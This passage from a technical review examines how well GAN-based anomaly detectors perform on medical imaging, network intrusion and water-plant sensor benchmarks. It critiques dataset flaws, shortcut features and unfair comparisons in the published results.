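| AE-FLOW, a detector proposed in 2022 | 0.982 |
| Basic autoencoder of Cai and colleagues | 0.964 |

SALAD appears more than 13 percentage points better when compared with the quoted autoencoder, but it is no better than an autoencoder with ordinary default settings. The same happened with Hyper-Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract. Papers quoted 0.907 for f-AnoGAN and up to 0.996 for newer designs, while the basic autoencoder reached 0.995.

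The effect has both helped and hurt GANs. Between about 2017 and 2019 they were the new designs, and comparison with a weak autoencoder made them look like a clear improvement. Later they became baselines themselves, and the quoted 0.851 for f-AnoGAN may understate what a careful developer could get from it. The table does not show that a simple autoencoder is better than f-AnoGAN on OCT2017, because the two numbers come from different implementations. The MedIAnomaly results are a fairer comparison, and f-AnoGAN usually wins there.

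Cai and colleagues also explain why such a simple model can nearly solve these datasets. In Hyper-Kvasir, the normal images have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal images have a black one or none, so a detector could tell most normal and abnormal images apart from that corner alone. The polyps also have clear edges and fill much of the image. In OCT2017, disease visibly distorts the layers of the retina, which look simple and regular in healthy eyes. A near-perfect AUROC on either dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find less obvious disease.

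### Outlining tumours

A researcher can check whether a detector responds to the lesion itself by comparing the regions it marks with an expert's outline. On BraTS2021, f-AnoGAN's Dice score, which measures the overlap between the two, was 0.285. If f-AnoGAN marked an area as large as the tumours, about 71% of that area would be healthy tissue, and the same share of the tumour tissue would remain unmarked.

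| Method | Best Dice on BraTS2021 |
|---|---|
| Denoising network | 0.711 |
| Plain pixel brightness | 0.587 |
| Diffusion (AutoDDPM) | 0.580 |
| Diffusion with simplex noise (AnoDDPM) | 0.515 |
| Autoencoder with feature error | 0.452 |
| Basic autoencoder | 0.392 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.285 |
| Diffusion with Gaussian noise (AnoDDPM) | 0.181 |

Marking the brightest pixels as tumour did twice as well as f-AnoGAN. The benchmark uses FLAIR images, a type of MRI on which most tumour tissue appears bright, so this simple rule finds much of it. Of the thirty methods, only the denoising network did better. Cai and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a detector with a brightness threshold when lesions appear bright. If a GAN does not beat the threshold, the comparison gives no evidence that its model of healthy anatomy improves on using brightness alone.

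Even these Dice scores are optimistic, because Cai and colleagues used the test images to choose the best threshold for each method. They did this so that the comparison would not depend on how each developer sets a threshold, but a hospital would have to set one without knowing the correct answers for the images it analyzes.

f-AnoGAN's AUROC of 0.851 on the same slices looks surprising beside such a poor outline. One possible reason is the bias towards central slices. Another is that the two results use different scores: the slice-level score includes the critic's features, whereas the outline depends only on pixel error. The features may detect a tumour that the pixel map fails to locate. Either way, a radiologist who looked at the map to find the reason for an alarm would often be looking at healthy tissue.

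### GANs compared with newer detectors

GAN developers' own comparisons with diffusion models tend to favour the GAN. Walluscheck and colleagues trained an autoencoder and the diffusion model AnoDDPM on the same 1,180 CT slices as their GAN. Compared on 15 slices, the GAN distinguished bleeding from healthy pixels slightly better than either. In one example, AnoDDPM left the bleeding inside a fluid-filled chamber of the brain in its reconstruction, so the difference map could not show it. They also tried a published GAN for emergency head CT triage on their images, but its reconstructions differed too much from the originals for a useful comparison.

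In MedIAnomaly, whether the GAN f-AnoGAN outperforms a diffusion model depends on which diffusion model it is compared with. f-AnoGAN had a higher AUROC than AnoDDPM with simplex noise on six of the seven datasets, which agrees with Walluscheck and colleagues. Compared with AutoDDPM, which masks suspicious regions and fills them in from their healthy surroundings, f-AnoGAN had a higher AUROC on four datasets and a lower one on three. AutoDDPM had the higher mean across all seven, but only because of the tissue images. Without them, the means are 0.800 for f-AnoGAN and 0.794 for AutoDDPM. Both diffusion models were much better than f-AnoGAN at outlining tumours.

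Newer benchmarks focus on designs other than GANs. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) tested detectors from several fields on strokes, tumours, multiple sclerosis and white matter hyperintensities (bright spots common in older brains). Reconstruction methods, many of them based on diffusion, performed best overall, led by Disyre and ANDi. Detectors that compare pretrained features were more robust when the data differed from the training set. A hospital that buys a detector trained elsewhere may therefore find that the most accurate method in the benchmark is not the most accurate on its own scanners. Like MedIAnomaly, the benchmark reports the best Dice on the test set, a practice it describes as open to bias but standard in the field.

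*A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses four methods to represent the field, and none is a GAN. Two are diffusion models. The third, PatchCore, stores features of normal image regions and measures how far each new region is from its closest match. The fourth, EfficientAD, trains one network to reproduce another's outputs on normal images and looks for places where the two networks' outputs differ.

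Some recent designs have kept something like the GAN's discriminator. In *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection*, Wan, Cai and colleagues (2026) hide parts of a normal image's compressed representation and let a diffusion model fill them in. They then train a classifier on pairs of original and reconstructed images and use its output as the anomaly score for the whole image. A GAN's discriminator has a similar task, but here the examples come from a diffusion model. The difference between an image and its reconstruction is used only to locate the anomaly. Wan and colleagues report that their method had the best overall results of those they compared on five datasets of brain MRI, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays. As with the early GANs, the developers made this comparison themselves.

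Pretrained features take the least computation of the alternatives, since they require no training of a deep network. In MedIAnomaly, they outperformed f-AnoGAN on lung opacities, tissue and one brain dataset, and came within 0.003 of it on glaucoma. Results depend heavily on how a developer uses the features. CFA, a factory inspection method that also uses a pretrained network, reached an AUROC of only 0.651 on lung opacities, against 0.870 for the simple statistical model. Cai and colleagues suggest that medical anomalies often blend into the surrounding tissue and are subtler than the defects such methods were designed to find.

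AnomalyCLIP, which uses a model trained on images and their descriptions, is equally uneven. Without any training on the medical datasets, its released version scored 0.958 on one set of brain tumour images and 0.518 on the chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding. No family of detectors in the benchmark is reliable on every type of image, so a hospital that replaces a GAN with a newer design would still have to test it on its own patients' scans.

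### Which lesions are missed

Contrast with the surrounding tissue best predicts whether these detectors find a lesion. Wittmann and colleagues reviewed retinal studies and found that detectors do best on lesions with sharp edges and a large difference in brightness. GAN-based methods have found pockets of fluid (which look dark on OCT), small bright spots, and membranes on the retinal surface. Changes without a clear edge are harder to detect. Wittmann and colleagues give the example of reduced reflectivity in the ellipsoid zone, a thin band in the light-sensing cells, which makes the band look fainter than it should.

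The brain studies show the same pattern. MADGAN did best on metastases brightened by contrast agent, and the CT detector on fresh blood. Walluscheck and colleagues expect their method to miss very subtle lesions, because its score depends on differences in grey level. Mammography is also difficult because a cancer may be barely brighter than the healthy tissue around it. Dense healthy tissue also caused false alarms, which Park and colleagues tried to reduce by averaging over several matches.

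Lesion size matters mainly when the detector averages its errors over an image, because a small lesion then adds little to the average. Han, Rundo and colleagues found that large changes, such as multiple strokes, raised the average error far more than small local ones, such as brain abscesses. They also tried averaging only over the ten consecutive groups of slices with the largest errors. This should have helped if healthy slices were diluting the lesion's error, but the AUROC for metastases rose only from 0.888 to 0.905 in one version and fell slightly in another. For the mixed group of other diseases, it fell from 0.618 to 0.607. Much of the dilution probably happens within each slice, where a small lesion's error is averaged with errors on healthy tissue.

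Among correctly oriented chest X-rays of adults, the highest-scoring images mostly showed large abnormalities, such as a mass or pneumonia throughout a lung. Small lesions can also be detected. AnoGAN flagged tiny bright spots in the retina, where the contrast is high and each patch covers only a small area. The denoising network and AutoDDPM also outlined small brain tumours well in Cai and colleagues' examples.

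A third group of lesions differs from healthy tissue in shape or arrangement but hardly in brightness. The clearest example is the tumour cells in the Camelyon16 images, which both GANs failed to detect. Early dementia is another, since the brain shrinks slightly in many places without a single visible lesion. MADGAN's AUROC of up to 0.750 for very mild dementia shows that a GAN can detect some of these changes. Even at 0.750, however, if one healthy person's scan is compared with one patient's, the healthy scan gets the higher anomaly score about a quarter of the time.

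These differences affect the main argument for training only on normal images, which is that it can catch diseases nobody has listed. In all three tests that compared one conspicuous disease with a broad mixture, the mixture was harder to detect.

| Test | Conspicuous disease | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nakao and colleagues, chest X-rays | Lung opacities, 0.838 | All other abnormalities, 0.704 |
| MADGAN with seven attention modules, brain MRI | Metastases, 0.921 | Various other diseases, 0.613 |
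| f-AnoGAN in MedIAnomaly, chest X-rays | Lung opacities, 0.808 | 14 kinds of finding, 0.747 |

The third comparison uses two datasets, so other differences between them may also affect the result. Still, a hospital that wants a detector for unexpected findings should expect performance closer to the right-hand column. It should also ask for separate results on each disease, because an average over all abnormal images can hide a disease that the detector almost never finds.

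## Benchmark tests on network traffic

Unlike the scans in medical benchmarks, which experts label for disease, real network traffic is seldom labeled, and privacy concerns keep most of it unpublished. Researchers therefore build small test networks, run ordinary programs and attack tools on them, and record the traffic. GAN-based detectors have scored well on these recordings, but audits have since found so many errors and accidental clues in the recordings that very simple programs score equally well on many of them.

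### What a detector receives

Most of these detectors work on flow records. A flow consists of the packets exchanged between two network addresses within a time limit, using the same pair of ports (numbers that identify programs) and the same protocol. Software summarizes each flow in one row of a table, which lists its duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, the time between packets and similar statistics. CICFlowMeter, the program used to make the popular CICIDS2017 dataset, calculates about 80 such statistics. The row leaves out the content of the packets. A web request carrying a malicious database command can therefore have the same row as a harmless request of the same length, and no detector could distinguish them from the row alone.

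Other detectors work on the packets themselves. LUCID, a supervised detector of denial-of-service attacks (floods of requests that overwhelm a server), takes ten measurements from each of the first few packets in a flow. It arranges them in a grid so that a neural network designed for images can process them.

In a car, the items are messages on the controller area network (CAN), which links the engine, brakes and other components. A standard CAN message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data but no sender address. Many components repeat the same messages at fixed intervals, so traffic inside a car is much more regular than traffic on an office network.

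### Adapting a GAN to mixed fields

GANs for images usually have convolutional layers, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring columns in a table of network connections have no such relation, so Zenati and colleagues built EGBAD and ALAD from fully connected layers when they tested them on network traffic. The dataset, KDD99, describes each connection by 41 fields, of which 34 are numbers and 7 are categories such as the protocol. Zenati and colleagues replaced each category with a group of inputs, one for each possible value, and set the input for the actual value to 1 and the others to 0. This *one-hot encoding* gave 121 inputs in all. They rescaled every input to a common range, using its smallest and largest values. EGBAD's generator turns a latent code of 32 numbers into 121 outputs.

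Rescaling byte counts and one-hot encoding protocols both affect what the anomaly score can detect. Suppose the largest transfer in the data is one gigabyte, which is rescaled to 1. An ordinary transfer of one kilobyte becomes 0.000001, and a theft of ten megabytes becomes 0.01. If the model reconstructs the theft as an ordinary transfer, the byte count adds only about 0.01 to the reconstruction error. A wrong protocol adds 2, because one input that should be 1 is 0 and another that should be 0 is 1. The wrong protocol therefore raises the score about 200 times as much as the theft does. Taking the logarithm of byte counts before rescaling would reduce this imbalance.

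The encoding can also let the discriminator distinguish real records from generated ones while learning little about traffic. Real records contain exact zeros and ones, but the final layer of EGBAD's generator can produce any number, so a discriminator could recognise a generated record by a protocol value of 0.93.

### KDD99 and its reversed classes

EGBAD and ALAD gave GANs their early reputation in this field. On KDD99, EGBAD reached 92.0% precision and 95.8% recall, and ALAD reached 94.3% precision with the same recall. These figures do not measure how well a model trained on normal traffic detects attacks.

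About 80% of the records in the version of the dataset that Zenati and colleagues used are attacks, which makes it awkward to call attacks the anomaly. Following earlier studies, the team trained the GANs only on attacks and treated legitimate traffic as the anomaly. The recall of 95.8% is therefore the share of legitimate connections that the detector flagged as anomalous.

To detect attacks with these results, an operator would have to reverse them, treating flagged connections as legitimate and unflagged ones as attacks. The test half of the dataset has about 247,000 records, and the protocol flags the 20% with the highest scores, or about 49,400. ALAD's precision implies that about 2,800 of these are attacks, and its recall implies that it fails to flag about 2,060 legitimate connections. The operator would therefore catch 98.6% of attacks and raise false alarms on 4.2% of legitimate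 traffic. On the network described earlier, with 100 attacks among a million daily flows, that would mean about 42,000 false alarms a day. A new kind of attack would be a worse problem because it would look unlike the attacks in the training data. It would probably receive a high score, and the operator would take it for legitimate traffic.

The attacks in KDD99 are also unusually easy to model. About 98% of the attack records in this version come from two kinds of flood, smurf and neptune, which each consist of many nearly identical connections. Ordinary traffic on a working network is far more varied, so a GAN's ability to learn these floods is poor evidence that it could learn normal traffic.

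The 20% threshold is another advantage an operator would not have, because it matches the true share of legitimate records in the dataset. On the network with 100 attacks in a million flows, flagging the top 20% would raise 200,000 alarms a day.

Some of the published figures also conflict. If a detector always flags exactly 20% of the records, its precision and recall must rise and fall together, but EGBAD's precision varied about seven times as much as its recall over ten runs. Ties may explain this, because identical records receive identical scores and the software may have flagged every record tied at the threshold. Both papers also list AnoGAN as a baseline with an F1 of 0.887, which is higher than both its precision (0.879) and its recall (0.830). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot exceed both, and these values give an F1 of about 0.85.

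### In-vehicle networks and malware files

GIDS, which Seo, Song and Kim introduced in 2018, applies a GAN to messages on a car's internal network, the CAN bus. It uses one-hot encoding to turn the identifiers of 64 successive messages into a small black-and-white image, which a convolutional GAN can process with little modification. GIDS has two discriminators. The first learns from known attacks, and the second learns without attack data to separate normal images from the generator's output. Seo, Song and Kim reported an average accuracy of about 98% for the second discriminator on four kinds of attack, which included flooding the network and faking messages about engine speed and gear.

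A car may send 2,000 messages a second, enough for about 31 images. If the false alarm rate were also 2%, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 1.6 seconds. GIDS could still be useful if it reported an attack only after several alarms in a row, since an injection attack usually affects many successive images. But it builds the images only from message identifiers, so it could not detect an attacker who changed the data in a message without changing the order of identifiers.

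Much of the more recent GAN research on network traffic is GAN-assisted. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) and *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (Basuki and Kurniasih, 2026) both use GANs to generate training data for intrusion detectors. The second uses the CICIDS2017 dataset. A review, *Integration of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026), describes a system by Nie and colleagues in which the discriminator itself classifies traffic, but it trains on examples of attacks. These systems may detect known attacks well, but their results cannot show whether a GAN trained only on normal traffic can detect new ones.

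The most thorough recent test in computer security of a GAN trained only on normal data was on a related task, detecting malicious program files. SAGEGAN reached an AUROC of 89.8% on files from 214 malware families. Wijayasiri and colleagues limited both benign and malicious files to between 2 and 50 megabytes so that the detector could not separate them by size alone. They also trained eight other models on the same files for comparison.

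| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAGEGAN | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| ECBiGAN | 86.4% | 83.1% |
| GANomaly | 84.7% | 80.9% |
| f-AnoGAN | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Plain GAN | 62.5% | 63.9% |

The differences suggest that a GAN's design matters a great deal for this task. The test does not show whether a GAN is needed, because it included no methods without adversarial training, such as an isolation forest or a plain autoencoder. The harmless and malicious files also came from different collections, which may differ in ways unrelated to whether the files are malicious.

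SAGEGAN did even better on malware from two other collections, with an AUROC of 99.2% on files from a 2015 Microsoft contest and 99.0% on a set assembled by Michael Lester. Wijayasiri and colleagues caution that these files may be easier to separate from modern harmless software. Microsoft also removed the standard header from every file before release, and the missing header alone could make the files look abnormal. These objections apply less to the Lester result, because the harmless files came from the same source as the malware.

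A program file also differs from a flow record because it contains the attacker's code, while a flow record contains only statistics about communication between computers. SAGEGAN's results therefore can't substitute for results on traffic.

### Duplicates in KDD99 and NSL-KDD

KDD99 comes from simulated traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded in the late 1990s for DARPA, the US defence research agency. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee et al., 2009) found that about 78% of the full training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Duplicates can make a test meaningless. A model can succeed by memorising records that appear in both the training and the test data, and if an attack appears 10,000 times in the test data, one correct decision counts 10,000 times.

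The second problem matters more for a detector trained only on normal traffic, because its training data contains no attacks. EGBAD and ALAD had both problems, since they were trained on attacks and tested on a random half of the same dataset.

Tavallaee and colleagues removed the duplicates and deliberately kept a larger share of the records that classifiers found difficult. On the resulting test set, part of a new dataset called NSL-KDD, one decision-tree classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 81%. Some of this fall came from choosing harder records rather than from removing duplicates. NSL-KDD is better balanced but still samples the same traffic. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) left both datasets out of their audit because researchers had long known that the DARPA recordings were faulty.

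### Broken flows and wrong labels in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to replace older datasets with more modern and varied traffic. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, gives the most detailed account of the dataset's errors. It traces one error to how CICFlowMeter, the tool that grouped packets into flows, decides that a connection has ended. Under TCP, the internet's main transmission protocol, each side sends a closing signal, called FIN, when it has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the few packets that followed became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These meaningless fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset, and about half of some attack classes.

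The dataset's labels are also flawed. Its creators labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacker's computer and a victim's during a certain period, regardless of its contents. Many of these flows carry no data from the attacker. For example, about two thirds of infected computers' attempts to contact their controller failed, but the resulting flows are still labelled "Bot." In addition, the DoS Hulk tool, which produced the largest class of attack flows, had a programming error that made the attack ineffective.

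Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows from the recorded packets and separated attempted attacks from real ones. They then trained a random forest, a supervised classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original and corrected data.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
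| Web script injection (XSS) | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Database injection (SQL) | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| All classes, weighted by size | 2,827,912 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

None of these changes are visible in the overall F1. On the original data, the classifier missed 55% of bot flows, but bot flows make up only 0.07% of the dataset. Floods and port scans (checks for open entry points) account for about 93% of its attack flows, so a detector can have an excellent average while missing most of the rarer attacks. The last two rows of attacks are too small for firm conclusions, since only about seven script injections and three database injections remained in the corrected test set.

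Other audits confirmed that the problem goes beyond one program's mistake. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets and attacks not labelled as attacks. *Network Intrusion Detection* presents a new program for extracting the flows and reports significantly better results for every machine-learning algorithm tested on its output. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, also examined the successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and found many undocumented errors in both datasets.

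These measurements concern supervised classifiers, and the same corrections could raise or lower the measured performance of a GAN trained on normal traffic. Empty connections labelled as attacks may look just like harmless failed connections, so the detector would appear to miss attacks that never happened. Attacks labelled as harmless would enter its training data, and it would learn to treat them as normal. Correcting both errors should improve its measured performance. But the fragments of attack flows may have unusual values that make them easy to flag, and removing them could lower its recall.

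### Features that give the attack away

Even a correctly labelled dataset can be too easy to classify. Flood and colleagues examined over 65 attack classes in seven datasets, including the two from the Canadian institute, and found features that separated attacks from harmless traffic for reasons unrelated to the attack. In UNSW-NB15, another widely used dataset, the protocol and time-to-live values alone separated the two with 98% accuracy. Time-to-live is a counter that limits how many steps a packet can take through a network, and its starting value depends on the operating system. The harmless and malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15 involved different mixtures of operating systems. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan had found a similar clue in DARPA's 1999 recordings in 2003.

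In CICIDS2017, all the denial-of-service tools attacked the same web page. As a result, the total size of the server's replies was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows from these tools and in none of the harmless flows. Flood and colleagues measured twelve attack classes and found that a random forest given one feature at a time could reach an F1 of at least 0.96 for nine of them.

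Such clues would also help a GAN trained on harmless traffic. If that traffic never includes replies of 11,595 bytes, a reply of that size may raise the reconstruction error, and the GAN would appear to have detected a denial-of-service attack. An attack on a page of another size might not raise the error.

Flood and colleagues showed how much this can exaggerate the benefit of a complex detector. They compared LUCID with a random forest that used three features: total packet size, total TCP size and duration. Both reached an F1 of 0.997 on CICIDS2017. When they removed failed connections, the random forest's F1 rose to 1.000.

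They also retested CADE, which learns from some classes of traffic and tries to detect any class absent from its training data. CADE is not a GAN, but it is closer to anomaly detection than the other systems they retested. The original test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 included the time of each flow as a feature, and each attack in that dataset took place within a short period. The table gives CADE's F1 for each unseen attack.

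| Unseen attack | Original data, with time | Corrected data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.497 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.996 |

Removing only the time reduced the detection of two attacks to almost nothing. When the data were also corrected, the score for one attack returned to near-perfect, while the score for the other fell to zero. Scores on the original data, whether high or low, were therefore a poor guide to the detector's performance on the corrected data.

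Some of the other datasets are especially unsuited to training on normal traffic alone. Bot-IoT contains almost no harmless traffic. In ToN-IoT, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class are ordinary lookups of internet addresses, which a good detector should not flag. Several datasets include attacks on closed ports, where the victim's computer refuses the connection and thousands of flows look the same.

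Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers, mostly from leading security conferences. Almost all used mislabelled or unclear data, and none mentioned that some of the attacks in the data had failed. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) note in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that researchers have published many new datasets in response to the shortage of data. These may help, but UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017 were also meant to be improvements, so a recent dataset isn't necessarily a good one.

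### GANs compared with simpler methods

A fair comparison would test a GAN and other detectors on the same corrected traffic, with the same information for setting thresholds. In the closest published comparison, Zenati and colleagues tested ALAD against an *isolation forest* on the reversed KDD99 test. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random fields. Unusual records tend to end up alone after a few splits, so the number of splits serves as the anomaly score.

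| Method | Type | F1 on reversed KDD99 |
|---|---|---|
| ALAD | GAN | 0.950 |
| EGBAD | GAN | 0.937 |
| DAGMM | Autoencoder with a statistical model of its codes | 0.937 |
| Isolation forest | Random trees | 0.929 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around the training data | 0.795 |

ALAD leads the isolation forest by 0.021, but the forest used the default settings of a standard software library, and tuning might have narrowed the gap. On a small set of heart-rhythm records in the same study, the forest scored 0.530 and ALAD 0.515. The figures for DAGMM and the one-class SVM come from earlier papers, so small differences from them mean little. ALAD's extra training measures did not help on KDD99, where a version without them reached 0.955. The table gives a company choosing a detector little reason to accept the greater cost and less stable training of a GAN.

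More recent comparisons omit GANs. Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, tested four methods on CICIDS2017, using both known attacks and types absent from training. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around an item with the density around its neighbours, caught most unknown attacks but raised many false alarms. A one-class SVM had the best balance of precision and recall, so its poor result on KDD99 does not predict how it will perform on other data.

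Graph methods use the pattern of communication between computers, which a single flow record doesn't show. A port scan, for example, may consist of flows that look harmless individually but all start from one computer. *AutoGraphAD* (Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros, 2025) turned each three-minute period of UNSW-NB15 traffic into a graph of addresses and connections and trained a variational autoencoder to reconstruct it. With only harmless traffic in training, AutoGraphAD had an average F1 over the two classes of 84.2%, compared with 82.5% for the best version of Anomal-E, an earlier graph method that passes its results to a conventional anomaly detector.

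AutoGraphAD had the higher F1 but missed far more attacks than the best version of Anomal-E. If 3.4% of the test connections were attacks, as in the dataset's natural mixture, the published accuracy and recall imply that AutoGraphAD caught about 78% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. The best version of Anomal-E caught nearly all of them with a false alarm rate of 3.4%. An operator who fears misses more than false alarms would probably prefer Anomal-E. Both methods also benefited from labels, which Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros used to tune Anomal-E's detectors and to choose the weights in AutoGraphAD's score. The inputs still included the protocol, which is one of the clues that Flood and colleagues found in UNSW-NB15.

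Neither study shows how GANs rank against graph methods, and ALAD's 0.950 and AutoGraphAD's 84.2% are not comparable. ALAD's score is the F1 for recognising legitimate traffic, which makes up a fifth of the records, while AutoGraphAD's is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic on a different dataset.

### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of promising research. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that the reason was more basic than the choice of method. Machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful activity unlike them. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and wanted mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to assume that everything else is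 suspicious. That assumption would be safe only in a closed world, where the training data covered every kind of legitimate traffic.

Real networks are far from closed, since traffic can change greatly within hours as people start large downloads, install software or misconfigure a device. Most of these changes are harmless. Errors also matter more in intrusion detection than in a shop's recommendation system, where suggesting the wrong book does little harm. An analyst must investigate a false alarm, and even a low false alarm rate produces a great many of them when attacks are rare. Sommer and Paxson also described a *semantic gap* between an unusual score and its meaning. An operator needs to know whether an alarm indicates an attack, a breach of company policy or a harmless novelty, and a high reconstruction error does not distinguish these. Finally, they considered sound evaluation especially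 hard because so little realistic traffic is public, and later audits strongly support this point.

Some developers still describe the same weaknesses. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025) states that detectors trained only on harmless traffic have false alarm rates too high for practical use. *IDSForge* (2026) adds that the detectors' decision boundaries are hard to interpret and go out of date as traffic changes. The developers propose alternatives in both papers, so they have a reason to stress the faults of existing detectors, but their complaints closely match those made in 2010.

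Detectors based on known attacks cannot be relied on to catch new ones, so operators have good reason to want anomaly detection even if it is imperfect. That need doesn't make its alarms more accurate. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to define a narrow threat, study the traffic closely and find out why a detector succeeds or fails, rather than to abandon machine learning. In-vehicle networks fit this advice better than office networks do, because their messages are regular and their range of legitimate behaviour is limited. A GAN such as GIDS therefore has an easier task than one that must learn all of a company's traffic.

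Progress on the semantic gap has been more modest. A GAN can list the fields with the largest reconstruction errors, from which an analyst may learn that the number of bytes was unusual but not why. *IDSForge* replaces the single score with rules about network behaviour, so the detector's decisions are easier to inspect. Wijayasiri and colleagues analysed how malware families differ from harmless files within SAGEGAN's layers, but state that this analysis does not identify the responsible code.

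Problems with evaluation may be the easiest to reduce. Flood and colleagues generated new denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of web page size and connection speed, where CICIDS2017 had only one. In the most uniform group of flows, the share of nearly identical pairs fell from 98% to 62%. They recommend testing detectors across different attack classes and datasets and explaining which features produced a good result. Testing a GAN this way would help show whether its alarms depend on the attack or on accidental properties of one test network.

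## Benchmark tests on sensor data from plants and spacecraft

Sensors in plants and spacecraft record water levels, flow rates, temperatures and similar quantities at regular intervals. A fault or an attack usually affects many readings in a row, so researchers must decide how many of them a detector has to flag for the event to count as detected. The same alarms can have an F1 score close to 0 under one rule and close to 1 under another. The papers introducing MAD-GAN and TadGAN, two GAN-based detectors, used different rules, and both reported better results than older methods.

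### MAD-GAN on two water plants

Li and colleagues tested MAD-GAN on data from two test plants in Singapore. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working version of a city's treatment plant, and Water Distribution (WADI) extends it with tanks and pipes that supply consumers. SWaT ran normally for seven days and WADI for fourteen before researchers began to attack them. In one attack on SWaT, they changed a sensor's reading of the water level in a tank from 800 to 200 millimetres. The controller stopped a pump in response, so the plant produced less clean water.

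| | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators recorded | 51 | 103 |
| Attacks | 36 | 15 |
| Readings in the test data | 449,919 | 172,801 |
| Share of those readings under attack | 12.0% | 6.0% |

MAD-GAN's generator and discriminator both consist of long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information from one reading to the next. To save computation, Li and colleagues first compressed the sensors' readings into a few *principal components*, weighted combinations that retain most of the variation, using five for SWaT and eight for WADI. MAD-GAN cuts the compressed series into overlapping windows and searches for a latent code that reproduces each window, much as AnoGAN does for an image. Each reading belongs to several windows, so its final score is the average of its scores across them.

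Li and colleagues count every reading separately and report three results for each plant, from the settings that gave the best precision, the best recall and the best F1. For comparison, we added rows showing the results of flagging every reading, calculated from the share of readings under attack.

| Plant | Result | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Best precision | 99.99% | 54.80% | 0.70 |
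| SWaT | Best recall | 12.20% | 99.98% | 0.22 |
| SWaT | Best F1 | 98.97% | 63.74% | 0.77 |
| SWaT | Flag every reading | 12.0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| WADI | Best precision | 46.98% | 24.58% | 0.32 |
| WADI | Best recall | 6.46% | 99.99% | 0.12 |
| WADI | Best F1 | 41.44% | 33.92% | 0.37 |
| WADI | Flag every reading | 6.0% | 100% | 0.11 |

The best F1 on SWaT is a good result, with about 360 false alarms among 396,000 normal readings, although the detector missed more than a third of the readings under attack. An operator would probably care more about how many of the 36 attacks raised at least one alarm, which these figures don't show. On WADI the detector missed two thirds of the readings under attack, and most of the readings it flagged were normal.

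The best-recall results are nearly worthless to an operator because the alarm would sound almost all the time. On SWaT, the detector found almost every attacked reading by also flagging about 98% of the normal ones, and on WADI it flagged about 92% of the normal ones. Li and colleagues call this acceptable because a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, and they use recall as their main measure. They also write that MAD-GAN reached nearly 100% precision and recall on SWaT, but it reached them only at different settings.

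Their test on KDD99 has a similar problem. About 80% of its test records are attacks, so flagging every record gives an F1 of 0.89. MAD-GAN's best F1 was 0.90, and its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 58% of harmless connections. At the best-recall setting, its F1 of 0.88 was slightly worse than flagging everything. Li and colleagues compare these results with EGBAD's 0.94, which is not comparable because it comes from the reversed test, in which legitimate traffic was the anomaly.

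### How much the settings matter

Li and colleagues picked these results after seeing how each setting performed on the test data. They tried ten window lengths, from 30 to 300 readings, and trained for 100 passes through the data. With windows of 30 readings, which they suggest as a safe choice, they also varied the number of principal components on SWaT. F1 was 0.37 with the five components they adopted. The ten alternatives gave between 0.22 and 0.24, hardly better than flagging everything. (The precision and recall published for five components imply a slightly higher F1, 0.42.) An operator who followed the advice on window length could therefore expect an F1 about half the 0.77 in the main results.

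The swings in recall described earlier add to the uncertainty. With windows of 180 readings, recall stayed above 60% but kept swinging until training ended, and Li and colleagues saw similar swings in EGBAD. But MAD-GAN's generator had mostly settled after 30 to 50 passes, according to a statistical measure of how closely its data matched real data. A plant operator without recorded attacks to test on therefore couldn't find a good stopping point by checking the quality of the generator's output.

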